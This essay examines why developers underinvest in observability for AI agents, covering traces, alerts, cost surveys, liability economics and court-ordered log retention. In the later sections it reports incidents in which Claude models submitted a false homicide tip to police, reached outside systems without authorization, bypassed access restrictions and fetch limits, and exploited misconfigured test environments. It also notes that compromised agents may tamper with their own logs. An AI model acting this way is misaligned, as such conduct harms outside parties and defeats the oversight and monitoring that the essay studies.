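# Why developers underinvest in agent observability, and which incentives change that

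## What agent observability is and how much of it exists

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human approval. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code, prepare insurance paperwork and diagnose outages. Most of these agents pair a large language model with ordinary code, called scaffolding, that assembles the model's input and passes the model's requests to the tools. Observability, an older term from software engineering, is the ability to work out from recorded data what a system did and why. The basic record for an agent is the trace, which lists the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and tool results of one run in order.

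The companies that build and run agents pay for this recording and checking, but other people may bear part of the loss from a bad action. Whether the companies buy enough depends partly on what is available and how much they already have.

### One run, step by step

Suppose an airline offers its customers an agent that can change bookings. A customer who has booked for two people asks it to cancel "my Friday flight" and refund the fare. The scaffolding sends this message to the model along with the airline's standing instructions.

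OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring data, divides an agent's run into "spans", one for each operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's operations. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which the project still marks as in development, covers calls to the model, each of which ends in a response or a request to use a tool. The documentation of Honeycomb, a monitoring company, lists the standard names for these spans, including "invoke_agent", "chat", "retrieval" and "execute_tool".

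In the airline's run, the trace starts with the invocation, which holds the customer's message and account. Next is a chat entry, in which the model calls a tool to look up the booking. The tool entry holds the booking reference that was sent and the record that came back, which lists two passengers on one fare. A retrieval entry holds the refund policy. The key entry is a second chat, in which the model calls a tool to cancel the whole booking. The reservation system cancels both seats and returns a confirmation, the agent issues the refund, and the customer gets a polite message. Every tool reported success, but the second passenger lost a seat without having asked for any change.

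With a full trace, an investigator can tell several explanations apart. The reservation tool may offer no way to cancel a single seat, the scaffolding may have trimmed the passenger list before the model received it, or the model may have had the list and misread the request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes in roughly this way, into system factors (training, standing instructions, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors in the run itself. To test such explanations, the paper calls for activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools.

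The activity log alone is often not enough to explain why an agent behaved as it did. When an update made GPT-4o overly flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. A trace of a single conversation doesn't record how training changes interacted.

Investigating a deliberate attack requires an even longer record. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what an investigator needs after someone has compromised an agent, including the model's reasoning text, every read and write to the agent's memory, the identity under which it made each tool call, and any delegation to other agents. They recommend storing the model's full input, because a malicious instruction on a web page may be there only briefly and leave nothing behind. They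 also recommend making this record resistant to tampering, since a compromised agent might manipulate its own logs.

### What alerts and stops add

A trace alone does not help the passenger, at least not that day. An alert adds a rule that checks the records and a person who receives the warning. An automatic stop adds the ability to block an action before it takes effect.

An account of running agents in production, published on the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) site, explains that an agent in a tight loop can use up its budget in seconds, before any warning reaches a human. The engineers in the account therefore put hard limits in place before alerts: a cap on steps, a call budget for each tool, and a block on identical consecutive calls. They then add alerts, for example when one session costs some multiple of that agent's recent average.

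None of this would have caught the airline's error, because the run was short, cost little and repeated nothing. The error would have been caught by a rule that holds any cancellation affecting someone other than the requester until a person or an independent check confirms it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that where such checkpoints are placed matters more than how many there are. Approval at every click defeats the purpose of delegating and trains people to click without reading, while a checkpoint after the payment or the cancellation comes too late.

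The airline example shows the difference between safety instrumentation, the part of observability that detects, stops or explains harm, and records that companies keep to cut costs or fix bugs. Much of the product market is aimed at cutting costs and fixing bugs. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a review of agent tooling, describes products that collect metrics, logs and traces and also help developers manage test data, track experiments and improve prompts. It highlights one tool for choosing models to control cost and another for caching that saves time and computing resources. Developers would want all of these features even if their agents could never harm outsiders.

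The same record can serve both purposes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists debugging, compliance auditing and analysis after an incident as uses of one set of logs. But the purpose affects how carefully a company keeps them. The CNCF account advises sending trace data in the background, so that if the trace store fails, the agent keeps working, though the company loses some records. This is sensible for debugging, because a bug that matters will usually show up again in another run, but the lost run may be the only one that matters to the passenger. The account also recommends a separate append-only log of every tool call, which is closer to safety instrumentation but takes extra work to build.

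### Who holds which piece

The airline's agent involves four parties. The model provider supplies the language model, the developer (here a software firm) builds the agent around it, the deployer (the airline) puts the agent to use, and the tool owner runs the reservation system. One company can fill several of these roles. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "developer" more broadly, for anyone who builds part of the system, including the model.

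They point out that the parties see different things. A deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs and could keep all of its inputs, but may choose not to out of respect for users' privacy. A tool owner sees only what reaches its own service. In the example, the reservation company received a valid cancellation with valid credentials and does not know what the customer typed. The software firm knows which version of the scaffolding was running. Only the model provider can examine how the model was trained, and only the airline knows that an angry passenger called. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, which summarizes a survey of 30 prominent agents, concludes that no single entity in such chains is clearly responsible.

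A tool owner may not know that an agent was involved, so Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. Few products have such identifiers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, found that 21 of the 30 agents studied had no documented default practice of disclosing that they are AI. Seven published stable technical labels and IP address ranges that websites could use to recognize them, and one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically.

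The passenger is in the weakest position. To get the seat back or receive compensation, the passenger needs to know that an agent acted, what it did, who authorized it, which organization is responsible for it and where to complain. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an operator can have a technically complete trace while the affected person has none of this information. Giving the passenger the trace would be a poor remedy because it contains the other customer's data and perhaps the developer's trade secrets. Shi and DiFranzo suggest smaller records for different readers, all linked to one identifier for the action.

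Their evidence comes from 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 37 clearly showed traces or monitoring, 6 clearly showed well-placed checkpoints, 2 a way to undo or repair an action, and 1 a way for someone to challenge it. The contrast is large but slightly overstated, because researchers writing about how agents use tools have no particular reason to describe a complaints procedure, and many documents were rated "partial" (40 for checkpoints, 28 for challenges). One person did the primary coding, and the researchers chose the sample for its detail. The pattern also holds among the 17 documents that were not research papers, which include technical documentation and governance frameworks, but the numbers are very small. Nine of them clearly showed traces and 1 showed a route for challenge. Shi and DiFranzo say that their evidence measures what the public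 can see and does not estimate how common the controls are.

### What it costs

Storage is the most visible expense. Each model call can have a long input, and an investigator would want all of it kept. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries by Splunk, which sells observability software. Observability cost more than the infrastructure it monitored in 57% of organizations, and half had received a surprise bill that year. These figures cover monitoring in general, so they are weak evidence of how much agents add to the cost.

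Engineering time may well be the larger expense. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an academic study of working agents, found that 17 of 20 teams had written their own scaffolding instead of using a ready-made framework, so they could not simply switch on a framework's built-in tracing. Tracing also has to be updated as an agent's components change. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, another vendor survey, found that 70% of regulated enterprises change the set of components behind their agents at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated ones.

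Most agents can tolerate the delay that logging and human approval add. Exporting logs in the background removes most of the wait for logging. Buffering can't shorten human approval, but 66% of the deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues had answers tolerated response times of minutes or more. Only 5 of the 20 teams they interviewed needed real-time responses, for example in voice agents.

Someone also has to read the records, but a company with hundreds of sessions a day can't review them all. The engineers in the CNCF account let software flag loops, tool errors and unusual costs, and people review only the flagged sessions. This keeps review manageable, but reviewers would never see a run like the airline's unless someone had thought to write a rule for it.

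Personal and other confidential data make observability harder. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data, and a trace will copy that data unless the developer removes it. The CNCF engineers remove sensitive material before logging because a log full of credentials is a security risk, apart from any legal risk of keeping damaging records. But removing too much destroys evidence. For example, the second passenger's name is personal data, but it also shows what went wrong.

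### How much of it companies have

Developers publicly disclose little about their agents. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 kinds of information on each of 30 agents as of December 31, 2025. They found no disclosed results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Ten agents gave users detailed traces of their actions, and six showed only summarized reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but four autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them.

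These counts describe what a customer or researcher can find out. The researchers read public documents, tried some demonstrations and ran no experiments on the agents. They recorded "none" only when they had confirmed that something was absent, and "none found" when they had looked and not found it. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company may keep excellent internal traces and publish nothing, and a seller of business software may show its test results to customers privately. Still, the Index shows that an outsider usually cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one.

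The main evidence on internal practice comes from surveys, most of them by companies with something to sell. LangChain, which makes software for building and tracing agents, ran a public survey for two weeks in late 2025. Its report, *State of Agent Engineering*, is much more positive than Gravitee (2026), a release from a company that sells management software for agents. Sekuj (2026), in *New Monte Carlo Research*, summarizes a survey that the data-monitoring firm Monte Carlo published in April 2026.

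| Source | Who answered | What they reported on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 1,340 self-selected professionals | Organization has some observability for its agents | 89% |
| LangChain | Same | Organization can inspect individual steps and tool calls | 62% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology chiefs and vice presidents | Share of agents without active monitoring and security | 47% |
| Sekuj | Engineers and architects at firms with 1,000 or more staff | Systems are easy to trace end to end after a failure | 47% |
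| Pogorelec | 2,050 IT and engineering staff | Organization can reliably catch a model's invented answers | 58% |

The figures conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. LangChain counted organizations, so a firm that logs one agent out of thirty has "some form of observability". Gravitee counted agents, but its wording combines monitoring with security, so it is unclear how respondents classified an agent with good logs and weak access controls. Monte Carlo's respondents judged whether tracing was easy when something had gone wrong, which is a much stricter test than whether they owned a tool. The samples also differ. About half of LangChain's respondents worked at firms with fewer than 100 people, and 63% were in technology.

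LangChain's 89% covers all respondents, including the many without a working agent. Among those with agents in production, the share rises to 94%, and 71.5% had full tracing. LangChain compares the 89% with 52% for "evals", scored tests of how an agent behaves, but that 52% counts only offline tests on prepared examples. Roughly 70% of respondents ran evaluations of some kind (29.5% ran none). The share that evaluates agents on live traffic is probably the most relevant to safety, and it was 37.3% overall and 44.8% among organizations with agents in production.

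Gravitee's headline deserves less trust. A press account on longform.social gives the mean share of unmonitored agents as 53%, but the company's release gives 47%. The company extrapolated its figure of three million agents at large firms by multiplying the mean of 36.9 agents per surveyed business by about 85,000 British and American businesses. Its incident figure also depends heavily on wording. Gravitee found that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident within a year, while the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent. The Alliance also found that detection and response took hours or even days.

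A tracing company gains if readers believe that everyone else already traces their agents, and it gains just as much if they believe that half of all agents run unwatched, so it isn't obvious which way sellers' interests would bias their figures. Answers about specific events that people remember deserve the most weight. In the Monte Carlo survey, 52% of builders said they learn of failures from customer complaints. Among builders who had deployed agents faster than their teams were ready for, 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. Respondents' rank also matters. Among senior leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene, yet half of that group had discovered an agent reaching data or systems they didn't know about.

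Part of the problem is organizational. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports from the Splunk survey that 38% of respondents worked where nobody had clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring. For 42%, the main challenge was that a different team was responsible for it.

Pan and colleagues had no such product to sell, and their study is the most useful corrective to these surveys. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then analyzed the 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that people do much of the checking. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human reviewers, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of benchmark tasks with known answers. Most agents also had limited autonomy, with 68% running at most ten steps before a human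 intervened and some able only to read data and draft reports. The study did not measure how many teams keep traces.

A missing monitor does not always mean that a developer has underinvested. An agent that can only suggest a fix to an engineer needs less instrumentation than one that can cancel a stranger's ticket. The study's sample overrepresents the researchers' own networks, and they warn against treating its percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. The data also date from 2025, and the protection described in the study weakens as companies let agents run longer without approval.

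Developers' stated priorities are consistent with the product market. When Pan and colleagues had practitioners rank their challenges, 38% put core technical performance first, 17% compliance and 3% governance. Outside pressure may change these priorities. In Cleanlab's survey, 42% of regulated enterprises planned to add oversight features such as approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated ones, though the difference may arise because regulated firms give their agents riskier work.

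## Why the developer's return falls short of society's

Suppose the software firm that built the airline's agent is considering a package of safety instrumentation. The firm would record every step of every run, hold any cancellation that affects someone other than the requester, and pay a person to handle the alerts. The package would cost c dollars a year. Each year there is some chance of a serious incident with a total loss of L, and the package would lower that chance by Δp. On average it would prevent losses of Δp × L a year.

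The developer would not save all of that money, because part of the loss would have fallen on other people. Call the developer's expected fraction s, the internalized share. A developer interested only in profit buys the package if

s × Δp × L > c

Society as a whole comes out ahead whenever Δp × L > c.

Say the package costs $120,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $5 million loss from 10% to 6%. (An agent that wrongly cancels thousands of bookings before a holiday weekend might cause a loss that large.) Society gains four percentage points of $5 million, or $200,000 a year, which is more than the package costs. A developer that bears 20% of the loss gains only $40,000 a year, so it declines. It would buy the package only if it bore more than 60% of the loss ($120,000 / $200,000).

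This developer can underinvest only if the package costs between $40,000 and $200,000. The developer would buy it anyway for less than $40,000, and nobody should buy it for more than $200,000.

The share s is the chance that someone traces the loss to the developer, multiplied by the fraction of the loss the developer then bears. If victims trace 40% of incidents to the developer and it bears half the loss in those cases, s is 20%. The developer can bear the loss through damages, refunds or lost customers. A firm with few assets can't pay large damages, which lowers s further.

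Δp is the least certain number in the rule, because serious incidents are rare and a single developer sees few of them. If the package actually cut the chance of an incident by two percentage points, it would prevent $100,000 in expected losses and would not be worth buying for anyone. The rule also leaves out benefits other than prevention. A trace may help staff end an incident sooner or help passengers get compensation. Security economists use a more general version of the rule, the Gordon–Loeb model, to decide how much to spend on protecting information. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply that model to controls on agents' actions.

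### Buyers who can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one

A developer might recover the shortfall from its customer. Suppose the airline would bear half of the $5 million loss, and passengers and other outsiders would bear 30%. The package would then be worth $100,000 a year to the airline. If the developer installed it and raised its price by $90,000, both firms would be $10,000 better off.

This deal works only if the airline can tell whether the package is there and whether it works. A competitor with no instrumentation can make the same promises and charge less. If the airline can't tell the two apart, it will pay only what an average agent is worth to it, and the careful developer loses money on every sale. Careful developers then cut back or leave, the average agent gets worse, and buyers offer even less. Economists call this a lemons market, after the American slang for a bad used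 car.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect such a market for the work of AI agents, with cheap, unaudited agents "inevitably" crowding out better ones. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a developer can offer a warranty and an airline can ask to inspect traces from a trial period before it signs. Catalini and colleagues themselves predict that buyers will pay a premium for work with tamper-evident records of how an agent produced it. Still, most of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had no published safety results, so a buyer who relies on public information has little to compare.

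Even a perfectly informed airline would pay only to avoid the losses it expects to bear itself, so the price it negotiates would not include the passengers' $60,000 of benefit.

### Launch dates

Instrumentation takes time to build, and a developer that launches late may lose customers. Suppose the delay costs the developer an annualized $60,000 in profit. This raises the cost of the package to $180,000 and the threshold for s from 60% to 90%. If the delay costs more than $80,000, even a developer that bears the entire loss will skip the package.

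Some of that lost profit is not a loss to society. If $45,000 of it goes to a rival that serves the same customers equally well, the package costs society $135,000, less than the $200,000 it saves. Competition can therefore make a worthwhile precaution look too expensive to each firm.

If every firm waited, fewer customers would switch, so each firm would lose less by waiting. This may help explain why the largest AI companies have discussed slowing down together. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), frontier AI companies have signed a joint letter on "pacing", and OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases or paused some training, though neither company is stopping.

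### Lessons that rivals use free

A good trace can also prevent accidents at other companies. Once a developer publishes what went wrong, every rival can check for the same fault, and the developer can't charge them for the warning. Incident knowledge is a public good in the sense that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else.

In one case from July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached real systems during safety testing, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found that its models had accessed outside systems without authorization, and that the two affected organizations it had reached had not detected the activity. OpenAI's disclosure helped uncover intrusions at organizations that had no dealings with OpenAI.

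In the running example, suppose the traces from near misses yield one useful lesson a year, and nine rivals with similar agents each use it to cut their own chance of a $5 million loss by half a percentage point. The lesson is worth $225,000 to society, more than the package saves at the developer's own customer, but the developer's return is still $40,000. Some lessons help fewer firms. Learning that one reservation system can't cancel a single seat is useful only to firms that use that system, while nearly everyone who uses a model could benefit from learning that it keeps trying to get around blocked actions.

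### Several firms, one package

The examples so far have the developer paying for everything, but the costs often fall on different companies. Suppose preventing incidents requires both $70,000 of tracing by the developer and $50,000 of spending by the airline on holds and on staff who answer alerts. The airline would save $100,000, which justifies its share, but the developer would save only $40,000. Neither company will therefore make the investment unless the airline pays the developer at least $30,000 toward the tracing.

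That contract is simple, but the airline would have to write it before anything goes wrong and then check that the developer keeps usable traces. The model provider and the owner of the reservation system may also have to join, since each holds records the other firms lack.

A contract also gives its parties no reason to pay to prevent losses that fall on others. Together the developer and the airline bear 70% of the loss, which is above the 60% threshold, so some split of the costs leaves both better off. If the airline bore only 20%, the two firms would jointly save $80,000 by spending $120,000, so they would decline even if they could bargain perfectly.

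### When checking is the scarce resource

Catalini and colleagues build the same shortfall into a model of the whole economy. In their model, the cost to automate a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, divided by the stock of human experience. Firms hand a task to an agent when automating it costs less than the human wage, and they check the result when checking costs less than a set budget.

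With a wage of 100, a feedback time of 30 and an experience level of 10, checking costs 300, so a firm with a budget of 200 leaves the work unchecked. If better traces cut the feedback time to 15, checking costs 150 and the firm does it. In the model, observability shortens the feedback time, while liability raises the budget.

The paper calls tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". Some of these tasks can't be checked at any price. For the others, the firm could check but, like the developer in the running example, bets that a failure would cost it less than checking would, and leaves the rest of the risk to other people.

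The result on underinvestment comes from a short extension of the model. Many deployers each choose how much effort v to put into verification, at a cost κ(v) that rises faster and faster. Their combined effort makes checking easier for the whole economy, through precedents, tools and shared knowledge. Each deployer counts only a fraction ϑ of society's harm when it decides. It therefore adds effort until

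κ′(v) = ϑ × D

where κ′(v) is the cost of one more unit of effort and D is the harm which that unit would prevent. D depends on how many agents firms use, how far those agents depart from what people want, and how much more of their work the extra effort makes checkable. A planner who counted all of the harm would set ϑ to 1. Since each further unit of effort costs more than the last, any lower ϑ means less effort than the planner would choose, and effort falls to zero when ϑ does. If κ(v) is v²/2 and D is constant, for instance, then v = ϑ × D, and deployers who count 20% of the harm make 20% of the ideal effort. They do some checking and stop too early, which is probably closer to how companies behave than the yes-or-no choice in the running example.

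The fraction ϑ resembles s but covers more. A deployer that paid for every loss its own agents caused would still gain nothing from the tools and lessons it passed on to other deployers, so its ϑ would stay below 1. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, mandatory insurance and audit-trail requirements to make deployers bear the risk. In their model, however, making each deployer pay for its own accidents would close only part of the gap.

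Catalini and colleagues do not estimate any of this from data. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they only sketch the extension. Much also depends on their assumption that human expertise limits checking. They argue that firms that use AI to check AI will get false confidence because the checker shares the agent's blind spots, but they assume the strength of this effect rather than measure it.

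Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of what AI checking can do. The company used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and found another intrusion from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged.

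No team of people could have read that many, so AI review has made checking cheaper than the model predicts, since its formula assumes that only humans review. The larger scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about incidents of the same kind, but the scan would have given the same result if Claude had missed a kind of misconduct that it doesn't recognize as misconduct.

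### How bargaining changes who invests

Catalini and colleagues treat deployers as a single layer of similar firms. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models two layers, one model provider and the several competing firms it serves. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking.

The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every firm that uses the model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own version, and finally chooses how much to sell. The provider and the firms each maximize their own profit and anticipate the later stages. Safety training reduces accidents with diminishing returns, and the firms' own data is more effective than the provider's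 because it fits their tasks more closely.

In the main version of the model, only the firms face consequences for accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. Tsoy also considers a version in which the provider is liable and finds similar results.

In the model, competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. This partly contradicts the underinvestment thesis. For example, Tsoy's profit formula gives profits of 57,600 each for two firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), unit costs of 0.4 each and a market size of 1 million. If one firm lowers its unit cost to 0.3 by preventing accidents, its profit rises by about 28,400 and its rival's falls by about 6,200. The firm would therefore pay up to about 28,400 for an improvement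 worth only about 22,200 to the two firms together.

The firm's incentive to spend is still too weak from society's point of view, even though it is stronger than would be best for the industry. In the same calculation, customers gain about 15,600 from lower prices and larger sales, which brings the total benefit to about 37,800.

The provider pays for safety training before it negotiates its fees, and the bargaining then divides the benefit. If each side got half, a provider that spent $100,000 to create $150,000 of benefit would recover only $75,000. The provider may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry's profits or for the market as a whole.

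A minimum safety standard for either layer raises safety in this model, but a strict one lowers profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak standard could reduce safety. Tsoy says the results differ because the earlier model uses a stylized cost function and does not directly model competition and bargaining.

Tsoy models investments in training data, so the results apply to observability only by analogy. The analogy works best for a tracing feature that a provider builds once for all its customers, and badly for rare disasters, which Tsoy excludes. In the model, firms' costs include only what they end up paying themselves, so competition pushes them to prevent accidents that could lose them customers or bring penalties. People who aren't customers can't put this pressure on firms, because they have no business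 to take elsewhere.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form to suggest that it might have information about a listed murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

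The police then found the tip in the website's records, labeled as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. In a statement, the police called on technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) presents the months of silence as their main complaint.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It groups the behavior into four categories: Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local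 agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic was the model provider, developer and deployer, so a badly divided supply chain was not to blame. The people exposed to harm were detectives and a victim's family, who had no contract with the company. The police had the tip in their own records but didn't know it came from an AI. If Anthropic had kept quiet, it would most likely have paid nothing, and s would have been zero.

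Because Anthropic disclosed the tip, it faced consequences that look large beside the direct damage. It received unfavorable press, and *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports a meeting with police officials. Anthropic also began changing how it trains its models and, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), cut live web access for its internal evaluations. When an incident at a well-known company is publicized, s may exceed 100%. The developer's expected share therefore depends heavily on how often incidents become public, and Anthropic largely controlled whether this one did.

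The 81-day delay also illustrates the gap between private and social value. Nothing suggests that earlier detection would have saved Anthropic much, but if the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent eleven weeks following a lead that the company's records could have disproved. The two dates don't show how much of the delay Anthropic spent finding the tip rather than deciding what to report.

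### When the shortfall shrinks or disappears

Records that help engineers fix bugs can pay for themselves. If the package also saves the developer b dollars a year in debugging, the developer buys it when s × Δp × L + b > c. In the running example, debugging savings above $80,000 a year are enough, even at an internalized share of 20%. A developer with a complicated agent could plausibly save that much.

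But the developer can buy just the part that pays for itself. If the $70,000 of tracing saves $90,000 in debugging, it will install the tracing regardless of the effect on passengers. It won't add the $50,000 of holds and alert staff, because they cost more than its own $40,000. The airline might pay for them, since it would save $100,000, but only if it can tell whether they work. Where the customer bears less of the loss, the agent will probably have good traces and weak controls, which resembles the pattern Shi and DiFranzo found in public documents. Debugging savings are therefore strong evidence against a general shortage of traces, but only weak evidence about whether developers underinvest in anything else.

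Large developers should invest more than the example implies. They have reputations to lose and enough money to pay damages, both of which raise s. They can also spread the cost across several agents. If the same $120,000 package protected four agents with the same risks, it would prevent $800,000 in losses, and the threshold would fall from 60% to 15%.

Anthropic's conduct after the July incidents fits this argument. The company paused some training and moved teams to security work, and Axios reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier meant to detect models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects this, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated monitors also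 searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though this compromised no outside system.

This instrumentation is costly and mostly protects outsiders, and Anthropic paid for it without a court order. But it came after the intrusions, and a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access would probably not have stopped the false tip, because that task involved real web pages from the start.

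Little monitoring is sometimes the right amount, as two changes to the running example show. If the airline's agent could only draft replies for staff to send, the worst loss might be $1 million. Cutting the chance of that loss by the same four points would prevent $40,000 a year, so spending $120,000 on the monitoring package would be a waste for society as well as for the developer. If employees already caught so many errors that the package cut the chance of a $5 million loss by only two points, it would save $100,000 a year, which is still less than its price.

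Surveys of how many companies monitor their agents can't show whether developers underinvest, because they rarely measure the size of the possible loss, the effect of the monitoring, or who would bear the loss. The case for underinvestment is strongest when an agent acts without review and affects people who are not its developer's customers, especially if those people are unlikely to find out which agent was involved.

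## How records can raise the developer's own legal exposure

In the running example, the developer bore 20% of the loss whether or not it bought the safety package. But the package includes a trace, which helps staff prevent incidents and also helps other people prove who caused the ones that still happen.

The developer's 20% share of losses is based on the assumption that victims trace 40% of incidents to the developer, which then pays half the loss. If full traces let victims link every incident to the developer, its share rises to 50%. The package would then raise the developer's expected annual payments from $100,000 (10% × 20% × $5 million) to $150,000 (6% × 50% × $5 million), even though total expected harm falls from $500,000 to $300,000.

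Fewer incidents save the developer $40,000, as before, but easier proof adds $90,000. The developer would turn the package down even if it were free. Its rule for buying becomes

s₀ × p₀ × L − s₁ × p₁ × L > c

where s₀ and p₀ are the developer's share and the chance of an incident without the package, and s₁ and p₁ are the same quantities with it. At these probabilities, the developer's payments go up whenever traces push its share above one third.

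The perverse result appears only when the share rises for developers that keep records and stays low for those that don't, so it is no reason to keep the developer's share low. A developer that bore 50% either way would expect to pay $250,000 without the package and $150,000 with it, a saving of $100,000.

A developer can also prevent some harm without the legal exposure by running its alerts and holds on live data and deleting the trace a few weeks later, before most victims have hired a lawyer. Deleting the trace would lose the lessons from near misses, which are worth more to rivals than to the developer.

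### The same problem in pollution control

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) models this problem in factories. A firm doesn't know how much harm it causes until it pays for an investigation, and then it decides whether to fix what it found. A regulator may also discover the harm, and is more likely to if the firm has investigated.

Suppose the harm is $100,000, and the regulator catches 50% of firms that have investigated and 20% of those that haven't. The regulator sets the fine at $200,000, so a firm that has investigated expects to pay $100,000 if it leaves the problem unfixed, and will fix it whenever the repair costs less than the harm. But a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $40,000. If the repair costs $30,000, finding and fixing the problem is worth $10,000 to the firm and $70,000 to society, before the cost of the investigation. If the repair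 costs $120,000, it isn't worth making, but investigating still raises the firm's expected fine from $40,000 to $100,000.

A negligence rule removes the extra fine for harm that wasn't worth fixing, but the firm still gains too little from finding harm that was worth fixing. Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark remedy is a higher fine ($500,000 in this example) for firms that didn't investigate, so that firms don't gain from ignorance. Since a regulator often can't see whether a firm investigated, they suggest going by what it can see, such as whether the firm disclosed the violation or made repairs.

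Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, propose something similar for wrongdoing by employees: high penalties, reduced for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Even a firm that met all these duties would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, or $2 million for a $1 million harm that is detected half the time. The firm would then still take the full cost of its business into account when deciding how much of it to do. Part of their argument depends on employees fearing punishment, so it doesn't apply to software, but the part about firms being reluctant to look for wrongdoing still applies.

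### Chatbot logs in court

In a lawsuit, the other side can request a company's records, and a judge can order the company to hand them over. The New York Times and other news organizations, which are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles, wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence. The magistrate judge at first declined to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs and asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say whether it would. On May 13, 2025, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

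The order covered temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through OpenAI's API, which the company had previously kept for 30 days, according to Willison in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. OpenAI formally objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order forced it to abandon its promise to let users control whether it keeps their conversations. The duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

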